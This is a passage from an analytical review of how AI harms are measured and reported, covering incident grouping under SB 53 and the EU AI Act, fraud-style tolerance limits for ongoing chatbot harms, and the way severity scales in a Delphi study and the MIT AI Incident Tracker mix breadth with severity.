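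The paper's account of the result is not entirely consistent. Elsewhere it states that the Grok case did not reach level 4 in any category of harm under the scale's numerical definitions. The case scored level 3 in several categories, and the scale has no way to add those scores together. The decision to escalate therefore seems to rest on the team's judgement as well as on the criteria. That judgement may well be right, particularly where children were involved, but another team could have used the same framework and stopped at level 3.

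The second difficult case was psychological harm to chatbot users. The paper reports that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or about 500,000 people, show risk factors for "psychosis, mania, or suicidal ideation", but OpenAI's 0.07% covers only psychosis and mania. The paper also treats these users as evidence of harm from AI, which the estimate alone can't establish.

Neither problem undermines the main finding that rules written for single incidents miss harm that accumulates. Gomez and colleagues base this finding partly on the wording of the laws. SB 53 refers to "a single incident" and has no provision for grouping incidents, while the AI Act mentions harm that spreads at scale but gives no method for detecting a pattern. The ten cases illustrate what grouping can change, but they are not an independent test because the same team designed the framework, chose the incidents and decided the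 outcomes.

### Tolerance limits for harm that never stops

Grouping doesn't help with harms that have no beginning or end. For example, a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users will contribute to somebody's distress every day. People will ignore an alarm that goes off every time, but without any alarm nobody will notice when the harm gets worse. Gomez and colleagues call such harms *standing conditions* and propose handling them as banks handle fraud. A bank expects some fraud every month and investigates when losses exceed a set limit.

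Under their plan, companies would first agree on categories of harm, because OpenAI's category of signs of distress and Anthropic's category of conversations that could distort a user's judgement only partly overlap. They would then measure continuously instead of publishing occasional studies. Finally, someone would set limits that required a report after a sudden spike, a sustained rise or a rate above a fixed ceiling.

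A tolerance can set a limit on either the harm rate or the number of harmful contacts. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million conversations a week and 1 in 100,000 is harmful, for a total of 1,000 harmful conversations. If use doubles and the rate stays the same, a limit of 1,500 harmful conversations would trigger a report, but a limit on the rate would not. If the rate doubles while use halves, only the limit on the rate would trigger a report. A regulator would therefore need both limits to catch both changes.

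Tolerances also work better for common harms than for rare ones. In a hypothetical example where 1,000 independent cases are expected each week, chance alone would rarely move the total by more than about 60, so a rise to 1,200 would be a clear signal. If the harm were death and four were expected each week, eight or more would occur by chance in about one week in 20. Many more people might die before a rise in deaths was statistically clear. This is a strong reason to keep a rule that a single death requires a report, and to use tolerances for milder harms that are too numerous to investigate one by one.

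The proposal's reliance on a baseline is a weakness. If a product is harmful from the first day, an alarm that responds only to change will not go off while the harm stays at that level. A fixed ceiling avoids this problem, but somebody has to decide how much harm is acceptable, and developers hold nearly all the data needed for that decision. Gomez and colleagues warn that without common definitions each company would in effect choose its own baseline.

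### Severity scales that count people

Many scales that claim to measure severity also measure breadth. A clear example comes from Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They ran a *Delphi study*, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts judged 24 risks from AI, each rating only those in their own fields. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. The scale defined those levels for ten kinds of harm, including these three:

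| Level | Privacy | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, minor | Breach of identifiable data on up to 1,000 people | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3, substantial | Breach affecting up to 1 million people | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4, severe | Breach affecting over 1 million people, up to a society-wide collapse of privacy | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
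| 5, catastrophic | Total surveillance state or global loss of privacy | Over 1 million deaths or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more |

Between levels 2 and 4, the privacy column depends almost entirely on the number of people. A leak of 900 patients' psychiatric records would be level 2, and a leak of 1.1 million people's names and phone numbers would be level 4, although the first leak would probably be worse for most of the people in it. The financial column, like the Cyber Monitoring Centre's money axis, measures the total loss regardless of how many people share it, so taking $1 from each of ten million people and taking $10 million from one person are both level 3.

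The levels are also hard to compare across columns. Level 5 begins at about 1 million deaths or $100 billion, which works out to $100,000 per death. The limits in SB 53 imply $20 million per death or serious injury, and OpenAI's figures imply about $100 million. Nobody intended these numbers as a price on a life, but anyone who uses the levels to rank risks is relying on some ratio of dollars to deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the examples at each level may not be equivalent, and note that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer to 100 million deaths than to 1 million.

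This makes the study's main results hard to interpret. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if companies and governments took no further precautions. On average, they rated the severity of false information at 3.44, close to the 3.49 for weapons and cyberattacks. But an expert could have rated false information highly by imagining either slight harm to most of the world or a collapse of democracy in one country, which would call for quite different safeguards.

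A single scale has practical advantages. Asking 272 people to rate breadth and severity separately for 24 risks in two scenarios would have doubled an already long part of the survey. For deaths, the number of victims is also most of what people want to know. Older scales mix the two measures too. In one that the AI Incident Database has used, "severe" harm includes the death of a small number of people, and the next level, "critical", involves many.

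The AI Incident Tracker, from a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), keeps more of the information separate. It uses a language model to classify 1,600 reports from the AI Incident Database, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*. It rates each incident's severity for the same ten kinds of harm and records numbers of people in separate fields. One view in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* shows incidents of medium or high severity in which more than 1,000 or more than 1 million people were harmed or exposed to risk. Users can therefore look for severe incidents that reached few people, which is impossible with a single combined score.

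Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, analysed 1,498 incidents from a June 2026 copy of the tracker's data. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents were rated 1, the lowest positive level, and only ten were rated 5. Their method measures how unevenly incidents are spread across the levels, and they caution that a high result doesn't mean that more people were affected. The tracker's separate fields are the better source for how many people were affected.

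The two measures are still not fully separate. The tracker's severity scale, like the one in the Delphi study, adapts an earlier scale from Georgetown University and adds numerical criteria. If it also grades privacy breaches by the number of people affected, a leak involving two million people would raise both the severity rating and the population field, and multiplying the two would count those people twice. The underlying reports are voluntary, and the MIT group has checked some of the model's classifications but has not yet completed a systematic validation. News reports also often omit how many people an incident affected, so a number filled in by a language model may be a guess.
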